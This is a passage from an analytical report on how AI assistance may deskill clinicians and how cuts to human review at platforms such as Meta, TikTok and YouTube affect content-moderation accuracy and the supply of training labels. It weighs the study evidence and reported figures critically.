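Budzyń and colleagues had already argued that the short study period was an advantage, since experienced doctors were unlikely to change much for other reasons in a few months. But in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, three of the study's authors describe the work as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real. They also agree that it provides little evidence about less experienced doctors.

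### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

The Norwegian trial, published in June 2026, found no loss of skill. Thirteen doctors at three clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
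| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Of the six experienced doctors, three got worse and three got better. Their results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a drop as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite possible.

Most of the gain that the inexperienced doctors seem to have kept is due to which of them did the examinations. Three of the seven performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in the last phase, and all three had started with below-average rates. Once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors, the change almost disappeared. The inexperienced doctors' examinations in the first and last phases were also an average of 17 months apart, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss caused by the AI.

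In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues infer that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result would be more relevant to audit samples, since radiologists who label an audit sample without AI would normally go back to using it for the rest of their work.

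A Japanese study with an arrangement closer to the Polish one still found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one hospital for three years. The hospital had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and the study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before AI arrived maintained a higher detection rate in the rooms without AI. The weaker doctors showed no significant change.

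Three years is again long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss, as Pedersen and colleagues note. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result but points out that the hospital's team included developers of the AI system and that none of the doctors were beginners. (It also says that the Polish fall was largest among less experienced doctors, which is a mistake, as that study had none.)

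Henry and East (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that, in the Japanese data, doctors found more invasive cancers and more high-grade adenomas without AI than with it. They suggest that the AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial polyps and away from dangerous ones. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team answers that the numbers were small and that these growths were too large for AI to make much difference in finding them, so the patients probably differed in some way the researchers had not measured.

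The counts in the reply support Okumura's team on the adenomas. There were 79 high-grade adenomas without AI and 72 with it, a small difference for groups of equal size. The percentages differ more (4.6% and 3.0%), probably because they are shares of the growths found, not of patients. There were 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25, so Henry and East's concern deserves a proper test.

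The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy comes from one short observational study in Poland. Deskilling is a plausible mechanism for its result, but there are several rival explanations. Two longer studies, from Norway and Japan, found no decline, though they could have missed a moderate one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, treats the Polish finding as a signal from a single study but does not weigh the Norwegian and Japanese results against it.

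### Trainees and radiologists

The one direct comparison in colonoscopy is evidence against the concern that doctors who learn with AI from the start may never learn to work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, followed six Polish doctors through their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all without AI. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the other three. They also seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting each bowel, perhaps because frequent alerts had taught them to look more carefully, although the timing data were missing for 38% of examinations.

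The study's confidence interval, from 2.9 to 7.6 points, is based on 6,000 patients. On the question of training, though, the study compares only three doctors with three others, and nobody assigned them at random. Orzeszko and colleagues cite detection rates from 14% to 36% among trainees, so a five-point gap between two groups of three could easily come from differences between the individual doctors.

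Radiology seems to have no equivalent study, either of experienced radiologists before and after months of routine AI use or of residents who trained with AI and then worked without it. *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a Swedish case study from December 2025, says that researchers still need to investigate whether and how much deskilling occurs in radiology. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review from October 2026, says that there is no direct evidence on sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans.

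The closest radiology studies cover short periods. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025), eight Italian radiology residents scored the severity of COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. Each resident read 50 images without AI, 50 with AI on request and 50 with the AI's scores always visible. When they had the choice, the residents asked for the AI's help in 70% of cases, and AI reduced their errors. They also resisted the AI when its errors were larger than expert radiologists considered acceptable. Their resistance is encouraging about automation bias, but the experiment could not show how well the residents would read X-rays alone after a year with the tool.

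Studies of medical students have mixed results, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*. Students who practised with AI on 100 hip X-rays became better at finding fractures, but those who practised on only 15 chest X-rays did no better than a control group. We can infer little from either result about a resident who spends years reading images that software has already marked.

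A radiology department could measure deskilling without a trial by adding cases with known diagnoses to the ordinary workload and having radiologists read them with the AI off. It would have to start before it adopts the software, because nobody can measure radiologists' earlier unaided accuracy once they have worked with AI for a year.

### When the model's accuracy moves

A model can also become less accurate while the people using it stay the same. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (Otokiti, Ozoude and colleagues, 2023) lists common causes, including new patient groups, new treatment guidelines, replacement imaging software and revised disease codes. A new scanner may also be a cause, since different X-ray machines are one possible reason Transpara scored cancers lower in Bergen than in Stavanger.

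Hospitals can look for such changes without any labels by comparing new images or scores with older ones. Suppose a model has always flagged 10% of scans, and 30% of those show disease. After the hospital installs a new scanner, the model flags 13%. If the extra flags are all false alarms, precision falls from 30% to 23%, and radiologists will discover this as they read the flagged scans. But if the model flags only 7%, radiologists can't tell from those scans whether patients are healthier or the model is missing disease.

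These alarms also go off constantly. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) quotes a specialist in hospital information systems who checks whether a model's predictions drift, "and they always do". The predictions vary between Mondays and Fridays, between seasons, and whenever hospital practice changes. The hospital sets thresholds and tries retraining when a model crosses them, but it needs fresh labels to tell which changes have affected accuracy.

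Label drift is even harder to detect from the inputs, because the images need not change at all. The colonoscopy studies, for example, used different definitions. Budzyń and colleagues did not count sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancerous, while the Norwegian measure included them if they were large enough. In the study by Orzeszko and colleagues, conventionally trained doctors found an adenoma in 30.3% of patients and a sessile lesion in 7.1%. If a clinic with those results began to count both, its rate could rise to as much as 37.4%. At that upper limit, the change would be bigger than the Polish fall, even though the patients, cameras and doctors stayed the same.

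Recording habits can have the same effect. The Norwegian doctors judged by eye whether a polyp measured 5 mm, using an instrument in the picture for scale, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that the inexperienced ones tended to overestimate. If doctors' size estimates get larger or smaller over time, the detection rate changes even though they are finding the same polyps.

Owens and colleagues report that a medical institution's laboratory system produced wrong results for six months, and nobody noticed until a researcher saw that the data made no sense. For a model that predicts laboratory results, this would be label drift, because the same blood sample would get a different recorded answer. For a model that uses the results to predict something else, it would be data drift.

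Repairing a model also takes labels, and the number needed depends on what has changed. The simplest of the methods Otokiti and colleagues describe adjusts the model to a new prevalence and assumes that everything else it has learned still holds. If prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, the odds of disease rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. Multiplying every patient's odds by 2.25 turns a predicted risk of 30% into 49%. This method requires only a good estimate of the new prevalence, which a modest random sample can provide. If a new scanner has changed how disease looks, engineers have to refit the model itself, which takes many more labelled cases. Otokiti and colleagues report that the general advice for small samples is not to update the model at all. A hospital that has automated most of its labelling may therefore discover that a model has drifted but lack the labels to fix it.

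### Who collects the labels

In the hospitals that Owens and colleagues studied, usually nobody was responsible for collecting the labels that would reveal a decline. They interviewed 21 people who work on medical AI, including hospital information specialists, clinicians, computer scientists and experts in law and ethics. Nearly all discussed drift or problems with data and modelling, and most could describe a specific model failure. People had discovered nearly all of these failures by chance or through improvised checks. Owens and colleagues call this a "responsibility vacuum", in which several professions help introduce a model but none takes charge of maintaining it.

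The chief medical information officer of a large academic hospital said the hospital did no monitoring about five years earlier, then began checking models once a year. At another large academic health system, staff look at a tool's performance some time after introducing it and compare the result with the published figures. Other participants described dashboards that track drift or break down performance by race and gender, but one called the full procedure "pie in the sky". In practice, it is often clinical staff who notice a tool behaving oddly and tell its developers. They are well placed to notice false alarms, but they have no sign of a missed diagnosis until the patient returns.

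Owens and colleagues blame incentives. Hospitals gain prestige by introducing new tools, fear being left behind, and are not always liable for harms they say they never knew about. The interviews are better evidence of what hospitals do than of why they do it. All the participants were involved in academic research, and the researchers found some through personal contacts, so the sample may overrepresent people who already worry about maintenance. It may also make hospitals in general look better at maintenance than they are, since large academic centres have more staff for this work than most hospitals. One legal and policy expert said that developers watch how their models perform at a large academic health system but have no idea how well they work at a community clinic in southern Idaho, where a model could fail without anyone noticing.

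## Platform records and staff accounts of moderation with fewer people

Online platforms make far more decisions than hospitals do, and they publish totals several times a year. Some have also cut their moderation staff heavily since late 2024. Their records give limited evidence of what happens when people review less, because most of the published figures count removed posts. They rarely show how many posts people looked at, which determines the supply of labels.

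### How much reviewing people still do

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would hand more enforcement on Facebook and Instagram to advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside vendors, which employ many of its human moderators. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of these vendors. Meta promises to introduce each system only after it has consistently done better than current methods. It says people will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police, and experts will train and evaluate the systems.

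Meta plans to give AI the repetitive reviews of graphic content, as well as areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders constantly change their tactics. The second choice is surprising because a classifier most needs new labels where the cases keep changing. Meta says the new systems adapt quickly to new code words and slang.

The change soon outpaced what the March announcement had suggested. Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) cites Financial Times and Axios reports that AI was already handling 50% of Meta's review tasks in June and that Meta aimed for 90% by the end of the year. The headline is misleading because the figures are shares of tasks, not staff. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) cites the Financial Times as saying that the target of more than 90% applies to specific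 content formats. Meta had also announced 8,000 job cuts in May, including some in teams handling harmful content, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

TikTok's *Follow-ups from 25 February oral evidence session* (2025), a letter to a committee of British MPs, says that AI reviews every upload and sends it to human moderators if it identifies a potential problem. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) puts the number of people moderating for the European Union at 3,738 in the first half of 2026, down 41% from 6,354 in October 2024 but up 64 from the previous half-year.

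*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that TikTok dismissed 300 people in the Netherlands and 150 in Germany in 2025, shortly before it announced cuts in London. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes another global round of cuts in July 2026. In Ireland, TikTok planned to eliminate 667 posts, 40% of its workforce there, but *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that 320 new posts would reduce the overall loss to about 300.

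The Irish tech workers' union says the threatened jobs include specialists who write TikTok's rules and experts on particular languages and markets, as well as reviewers. Losing these specialists and experts could make the labels worse even if the number of reviewers stayed the same, because reviewers' labels are judged against the policy the specialists write.

TikTok told the same committee in November 2025 that the London cuts, which put more than 400 jobs at risk, "would speed up and improve the efficacy of moderation" through AI, outside companies and specialist teams. According to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs’ concerns over AI moderation* (2025), the MPs complained that the company had not shared the data or the risk assessment behind this claim.

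The dismissed moderators dispute TikTok's motive for the cuts. TechRepublic's *TikTok Faces Legal Action in UK as Dismissed Staff Allege ‘Union Busting’* (2026) reports that about 400 of them lost their jobs before Christmas, in a redundancy process that began a week before a vote on forming a bargaining unit. Some have brought a claim for unfair dismissal. Workplace Journal's *TikTok faces legal action over unlawful union busting in London* (2025) cites company documents from May 2025 that support their case, showing that TikTok planned to keep human moderation in London until at least the end of the year. TikTok calls the cuts part of a "wider global reorganisation", according to The Independent.

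Job losses are a poor measure of how many human labels TikTok has lost, because if outside companies take over some of the work, people still make those decisions. The new workers may interpret the rules differently, though, so the cuts could cause label drift without reducing the number of labels.

### Automation shares and error rates

According to the European Commission, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems. Platforms at first reported in different ways, which made comparison difficult. Common templates took effect in July 2025, and the first reports using them were due at the end of February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect*, 2025).

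TikTok's figures depend heavily on the definitions used. The table combines the company's European reports, as given by TikTok (2025), Social Media Today and Drecksler, with worldwide figures from Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

| Area and period | Removals | Automated share | Reported accuracy |
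|---|---|---|---|
| EU, first half of 2025 | 27.8 million | – | 99.2% |
| EU, second half of 2025 | – | 93.8% | 97.6% of automated decisions |
| EU, first half of 2026 | 104 million | 94.1% | – |
| World, last quarter of 2025 | 175.3 million videos | 87% | – |
| World, second quarter of 2026 | 188 million videos | over 97% | – |

The apparent tripling of the European error rate during 2025, from 0.8% to 2.4%, does not establish that TikTok's classifiers became less accurate after the cuts. The earlier figure describes TikTok's "moderation systems" in general, while the later one describes only automated decisions. The later report also included comments for the first time, as Global Dating Insights points out.

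The 97.6% figure is the share of automated decisions that later checks confirmed as correct, so its usefulness depends on how those checks were done. If people reviewed a random sample of the removed posts, it is a good estimate of precision. If TikTok counts every removal that isn't successfully challenged as correct, it mostly measures how rarely people complain. TikTok reinstated 8.4 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, equal to 4.8% of the number it removed and twice the 2.4% error rate in the European report.

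The automated share has similar problems. If "automated" means the same thing in both worldwide figures, the number of videos that TikTok removed in other ways fell from 22.7 million to less than 6 million in half a year. That would be a large drop in human decisions, but a change in how TikTok classifies removals could produce the same figures.

Meta's 50% appears to be a share of review work, while TikTok's 94% is a share of removals, so these figures are not comparable either. Meta's lower figure does not mean that people there look at a larger share of what users post.

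A share of removals also leaves out videos that a reviewer checks and leaves up, although those decisions produce labels too. In the first half of 2026, TikTok removed about 6 million items in the EU with some human involvement, or about 13 per working day for each of 3,738 moderators. The moderators presumably spend most of their time approving videos, answering appeals or doing other work that these figures do not count.

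In another letter to the committee, TikTok (2026) presented several signs of improvement. In the last quarter of 2025, 93% of the videos it removed had no views, compared with 80% a year earlier, and it found 99.2% of the removed videos before anyone reported them. These percentages also count only removed videos, so a video that the classifier misses and no user reports does not lower them.

The letter also reports that "violative videos" fell from 0.7% of published videos to 0.5%. These percentages appear to cover only the videos that TikTok removed, so the fall could mean that users broke the rules less often or that the system missed more violations.

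### When YouTube's reviewers stayed home

In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's reviewers out of their offices. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes a choice between limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle and letting classifiers remove more videos without review, which meant accepting more mistakes. The company chose the second option, and removals more than doubled from one quarter to the next.

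The figures for that quarter come from International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos*, and the earlier number of appeals comes from The Verge Today. Google (2022), YouTube's owner, provides figures for a later quarter for comparison.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | under 5.7 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
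| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | about 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.5% |

(Earlier years are harder to compare, because Google corrected its method of counting appeals in June 2020.)

The success rate of appeals doubled, which is good evidence that YouTube wrongly removed more videos when fewer people checked the classifiers' decisions. But the increase doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer reviewers, because YouTube had also set its systems to remove videos more readily. Removals for suspected violent extremism and harm to children more than tripled, and the company had knowingly accepted lower accuracy there. Working without reviewers, the classifiers would probably have made fewer mistakes at the old thresholds.

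YouTube says that in an ordinary quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos flagged by its automated systems. Each of those decisions prevents a wrongful removal and gives the engineers a negative label. Without the reviewers, YouTube lost both the corrections and the labels. The company calls human review "necessary to train our machine learning systems".

The episode was probably too short to show what the loss of labels does to a classifier. YouTube was bringing moderators back by September, according to MyJoyOnline, and does not seem to have published a comparison of classifiers trained before and after the gap. The immediate rise in mistakes followed directly from removing videos that nobody had checked, so the loss of labels is not needed to explain it.

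### What a flag does to Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia offers a cleaner natural experiment because thousands of volunteers still made the decisions while software highlighted some of the cases. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2020) studied 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. A model called ORES estimated the probability that each edit was damaging, and a tool called RCFilters put a coloured flag beside edits above certain thresholds. Volunteers could then revert an edit, restoring the earlier version of the page.

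Edits just above and just below a threshold are almost identical in quality, but only those above it get a flag. The researchers therefore compared edits whose scores were within 0.03 of a threshold, and allowed for the gradual rise in reverts as scores increase. Any jump in reverts at the threshold should be an effect of the flag.

| Flag | Chance of a revert just below the threshold | Chance just above it |
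|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | about 6% | about 17% |
| "Likely damaging" | about 25% | about 47% |
| "Very likely damaging" | about 73% | about 80% |

These are the model's estimates for English Wikipedia. The last row is the least reliable because bots on some editions automatically revert edits above that threshold. The effect in the first row appears even though editors see the "maybe damaging" flag only if they turn it on, so the effect on those who do see it is presumably greater.

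In a blog post with the same title, TeBlunthuis notes that a flag makes an edit both easier to notice and more suspicious. The study cannot separate these effects, but they have different consequences for labels. If editors overlook unflagged edits, labels are missing, whereas if the flag changes their judgement of an edit they would have read anyway, the machine has influenced the label. The Snapchat experiment found little influence on professional moderators' judgement, but it showed them every post, so it could not detect an effect on which posts they notice.

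Either way, the record of reverts would be dangerous training data. If an engineer labeled reverted edits as damaging and the rest as harmless, edits just above the lowest threshold would be labeled damaging three times as often as nearly identical edits below it. A new model trained on those labels would learn to reproduce the old threshold.

The developers of ORES avoided this by asking volunteers to label edits separately, in an interface that hid who had made them. But they also added edits by established editors and assumed these were harmless. That assumption resembles the one De-Arteaga and colleagues tested on child-maltreatment calls, and it could teach a model to overlook damage by trusted editors.

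At the "likely damaging" threshold, the flag raised the chance of a revert from 15.5% to 44.5% for registered editors, and from 33.5% to 50.2% for unregistered ones. Unregistered editors attract suspicion anyway, and TeBlunthuis and colleagues believe the flags helped volunteers find damage by people they would otherwise have trusted. But the pattern was the opposite for another sign of inexperience, the lack of a user page. At the lowest threshold, the flag had a larger effect on registered editors without a page than on those with one.

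To check whether the extra reverts were justified, the researchers counted how often a third editor undid a revert. Third editors undid 3.08% of reverts of unregistered editors' work just below the "likely damaging" threshold and 2.81% just above it. The researchers take the decrease as evidence of fewer false positives. But the number of reverts had grown by half, so the number undone rose from about 10 to about 14 per 1,000 edits by unregistered editors. Third editors may also have seen the flag and hesitated to overrule it.

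The results apply to edits near the thresholds on one volunteer-run site. According to TeBlunthuis's post, a later study by Leijie Wang and Haiyi Zhu replicated much of the work but found that differences between Wikipedia communities may also affect the result. Paid reviewers who must decide every case in a queue may behave differently from volunteers who choose what to read.

### Meta's employees and the 13% claim

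Meta employees criticised the company's AI moderation in *The Guardian* on 25 November 2026, and Harrison Dupré (2026) summarises their complaints in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The employees described "skeleton teams" and AI systems that struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English. They said the systems often take down posts that break no rule and that users now have more trouble getting these mistakes corrected. One employee tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that those teams no longer existed.

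Accounts of the staff cuts differ. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), another report of the same story, reports that layoffs cut some groups by half or two-thirds. The second report also cites the group Repro Uncensored, which recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, a sixfold rise in the monthly rate. The count depends on how many people contact the group, and it does not measure how many of the accounts had broken a rule.

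The employees are in a good position to notice mistakes, although they may also resent a programme that has cost colleagues their jobs. Even if their accounts are accurate, they do not show that a shortage of labels caused the mistakes. The new systems may be worse than people at some tasks, or Meta may have too few people left to correct their errors.

No platform has published evidence that a shortage of human labels made its classifiers worse. To test this, a platform would have to train otherwise similar models on larger and smaller supplies of recent labels and compare them on the same random sample of posts. Large language models make the effect harder to predict. They can apply a written policy with far fewer labelled examples than older classifiers needed, so a smaller supply may do less harm to training, but Meta still needs human labels to check whether such a model applies the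 policy correctly.

Meta told *The Guardian* that in its latest tests the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content", and found 10% more violations. These gains are smaller than those in an example from the March announcement, in which AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and cut mistakes by more than 60%. Meta may have chosen one of its best results for the announcement.

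If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, the first half of the claim is about precision. If 10 of every 100 posts that people removed had broken no rules, the same was true of 8.7 of every 100 that the AI removed. The second half is about sensitivity. If people found 70 of every 100 violations, the AI found 77 and missed 23. Meta's statement doesn't include either rate for human reviewers.

It also doesn't name the standard used to judge which decisions were mistakes. Meta cannot have used the decisions of the people it was testing, since they would then have made no mistakes. It might have used a panel of experts, a second group of reviewers or the results of appeals. The choice could determine whether the AI or the people appear to make fewer mistakes, particularly if those who set the standard could see the AI's answers.

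Suppose that on a set of yes-or-no cases the AI is wrong 8% of the time and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, with unrelated errors. Experts decide the correct answers, but they see the AI's verdict and accept half of its mistakes. The AI will then appear to be wrong in only 4% of cases. The reviewers will appear to be wrong in 8.6%, because the experts also mark them wrong for correctly rejecting the AI mistakes that the experts accepted. The AI will seem to make less than half as many mistakes as the reviewers, although it actually makes more. There is no evidence that Meta ran its test this way, but the 13% is hard to interpret until the company describes how the test was run.

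The employees and the company could also both be right. Suppose 90% of decisions concern posts in languages the AI handles well, where it makes 20% fewer mistakes than people, and in the other 10% it makes 50% more. If people are equally accurate in both groups, the AI makes 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87 times as many mistakes as people overall, or 13% fewer. Meta could answer much of the criticism by publishing the results for each language.

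### Appeals as a source of labels

Appeals look like a cheap substitute for an audit sample, because users point out possible mistakes for free and the platform has to decide their cases anyway. Google writes that the number of appeals, though an imperfect measure, gives it a clearer idea of how accurate its systems are.

The main difficulty is that users choose whether to appeal. In the second quarter of 2020, they challenged fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals, and half of the appeals succeeded. YouTube reinstated those videos, so at least 1.4% of its removals were wrong, but nobody can say how much higher the true figure was without knowing who chose to appeal. The table shows two invented situations that would both produce almost exactly YouTube's results.

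| Out of 1,000 removals | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals | 70 | 200 |
| Share of those whose owners appeal | 20% | 7% |
| Share of correct removals whose owners appeal | 1.5% | 1.75% |
| Appeals | 28 | 28 |
| Successful appeals | 14 | 14 |

The records look the same even though the classifier in situation B makes nearly three times as many mistakes. An operator can't weight appeals as it would an audit sample, because nobody knows how likely a given user is to appeal. That may depend on their language, their free time and how much the video is worth to them.

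The number of successful appeals also depends on the platform's rules. In 2020, YouTube generally did not issue strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos it had removed without human review. Creators therefore had less reason to appeal, and some may have left wrongful removals unchallenged. Meta says its new AI assistant helps users see their options for appeal, while its employees say that getting a mistake corrected has become harder. Either change could alter the number of successful appeals even if the classifier stayed the same.

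The outcome of an appeal is not a perfect label either. The person who decides it probably knows the first decision and may defer to it. According to KPMG, complaint handling was also among the areas where auditors under the Digital Services Act gave platforms the most negative opinions. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) presents almost 50 million reversals as a success for users. The reversals did correct many mistakes, but the total doesn't show whether platforms were making more of them or getting better at admitting them.

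Appeals against removals also miss violations that stayed up, though users can fill part of this gap by reporting a post and contesting the platform's decision to keep it up. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes, overturned 70% of the contested decisions to leave up reported hate speech between April 2025 and March 2026. The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* gives overturn rates from 58% for YouTube to 83% for TikTok.

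Those rates suggest that the platforms missed violations even after users had reported them. But the sample includes only posts that someone saw, reported and then took to an outside body after the platform refused to remove them. The 83% therefore does not measure the share of hate speech that TikTok leaves up, or show that it misses more than YouTube does.

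## Random audit samples and what changes when a machine labels them

Posts in an audit sample are chosen for labeling at random, whereas appeals come only from users who decide to complain. Meta has measured prevalence with such samples since at least 2019, and both Meta and Pinterest now use AI for part of the work.

### Sampling views and removals

Meta samples views rather than posts, so a post that a million people see is far more likely to enter the sample than one that ten people see. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, people then label the whole post as violating or not, even if the sampled view showed only part of it. A second person may label the same post, and a third settles any disagreement. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them, such as in Groups rather than the main feed. This does not bias the estimate as long as Meta weights each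 view by the inverse of its chance of selection.

Posts can enter the sample whether or not they have been flagged. Facebook (2019) lists four reasons why someone might see a harmful post, and one is that nobody had detected or reported it. The sample can therefore include a post that uses slang the classifiers don't understand. However, it covers only the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, leaves out private messages, and does not draw on every part of the platforms for every type of violation.

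Prevalence doesn't measure sensitivity either, because calculating sensitivity would require Meta to know how many views its removals had prevented, which nobody can observe. Prevalence can fall because the classifiers improved or because people posted fewer violations.

Meta's *Precision* describes a separate sample, drawn from posts on which the company has acted. In December 2024, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes, excluding actions against large spam attacks. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first global precision figures, more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives figures of around 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram by mid-2026. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people produced. That share is small mainly because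 the total is so large, and at that rate 100 billion posts could still include up to 100 million mistaken removals.

About 3,500 labelled removals are enough to estimate precision to within one percentage point if the true value is 90%. Prevalence takes far more labels because violations are rare. Meta illustrates its method with a range of 0.18% to 0.20% for nudity. A simple random sample would need about 730,000 labelled views to produce a range that narrow, though stratified sampling reduces the number. For the rarest violations, Meta gives only an upper limit. If labellers found no terrorist propaganda in 7,500 random views, for example, the company could say with 95% confidence that the prevalence was below 0.04%.

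### Rescreening cervical smears

American medical laboratories had a similar obligation long before platforms did. Federal rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require them to rescreen at least 10% of the cervical smears a technologist has judged negative. Pathologists look at the smears the technologist finds suspicious, so the negative ones correspond to the posts that a classifier leaves alone. The rescreened smears must include some chosen at random and some from women at higher risk of cervical cancer.

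Rechecking a random 10% of negative smears gives patients little protection. Suppose a laboratory judges 50,000 smears negative in a year, and 250 of them contain abnormal cells. The sample would include about 25 of those, and a rescreener who catches 80% would find 20, leaving 230 women with a wrong result.

The same sample is more useful as a measurement. Multiplying 20 by ten gives an estimate of 200 missed smears, which is too low only because the rescreener also overlooks some. The calculation works only if the laboratory keeps the random smears separate from the high-risk ones. The sample is a poor measure of an individual technologist's accuracy, because someone who had read 5,000 of the negative smears would have about two mistakes found in a year, and luck could easily make that zero or four.

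### Higher prevalence without more violations

Labelling can change even when posts are selected at random so that the classifier doesn't decide which ones people label. The late-2025 rise in measured nudity on Instagram, which Meta attributed to reviewer training and workflow, was the third rise in a row that the company explained in this way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise that spring to improved measurement and said that views of such content had not increased. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an earlier rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training of the people who label the samples.

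| Quarter | Change in measured prevalence | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | Violent content up on Facebook | Better-trained labellers |
| Q1 2025 | Bullying on Facebook, 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% | A spike in sharing in March |
| Q2 2025 | Nudity up on Instagram | Better measurement |
| Q3 2025 | Nudity and violent content up on both platforms, bullying up on Facebook | Largely reviewer training and workflow |
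| Q4 2025 | Nudity on Instagram, 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% | Reviewer training and workflow |
| Q4 2025 | Violent content on Facebook, 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection technology |
| Q2 2026 (from Q4 2025) | Nudity on Facebook, 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% | Language models used in enforcement |
| Q2 2026 (from Q4 2025) | Violent content up by 0.05 points on both platforms | Real-world events |

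Going by the midpoints, the Instagram figure rose by about half in the last quarter of 2025. If the true prevalence stayed the same and labellers never marked innocent posts as violations, the earlier labellers must have missed at least a third of the violations. But the figure would also rise this much if the retrained labellers wrongly marked one more innocent view in every 2,900 than before.

The figure for violent content on Facebook, which roughly tripled between the end of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, is even harder to interpret. Over those three quarters, Meta cited more sharing of such posts, its own efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake, and reviewer training, but an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. Having the retrained reviewers relabel older samples would isolate the effect of training, but Meta's summaries do not include such a comparison.

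Label drift can affect precision too. A labeller who becomes more willing to call a post violating will also agree with more removals. If the same teams label both samples, some of the rise in Instagram's precision from just over 87% to around 92% may be due to the labellers' training.

Meta attributes several of the rises in the table to measurement and both falls to better enforcement. This pattern may be innocent, since training people to notice more violations pushes the figures up. Still, readers should examine a fall as carefully as a rise, particularly when the measurement method is changing.

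### The change of method at Meta

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, but that its experts would remain in charge of measuring performance. In the overview of the next report, which covers the first half of 2026, Meta attributes the fall in nudity on Facebook to large language models, which it says had closed "enforcement gaps". The overview does not mention the new measuring method, how many of the labels came from AI, or what human labellers would have found in the same sample. Meta's general explanation of prevalence dates from March 2025 and mentions only human labellers.

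The fall in measured nudity may well be real, but the same drop would appear, with no change in what users saw, if the AI labeller caught only about 70% of the violations that people had been catching, or if it wrongly marked slightly fewer innocent posts than people did. Measured violent content rose over the same period and most other figures stayed about the same, which is some evidence against a general loss of sensitivity but doesn't rule out a labelling change specific to nudity.

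The cleanest way to switch from human to AI labeling would be to have both label the same sample for a quarter or two and publish both sets of results. Readers could then adjust the older figures, or at least see how much the switch affected the results.

### Pinterest's daily sample

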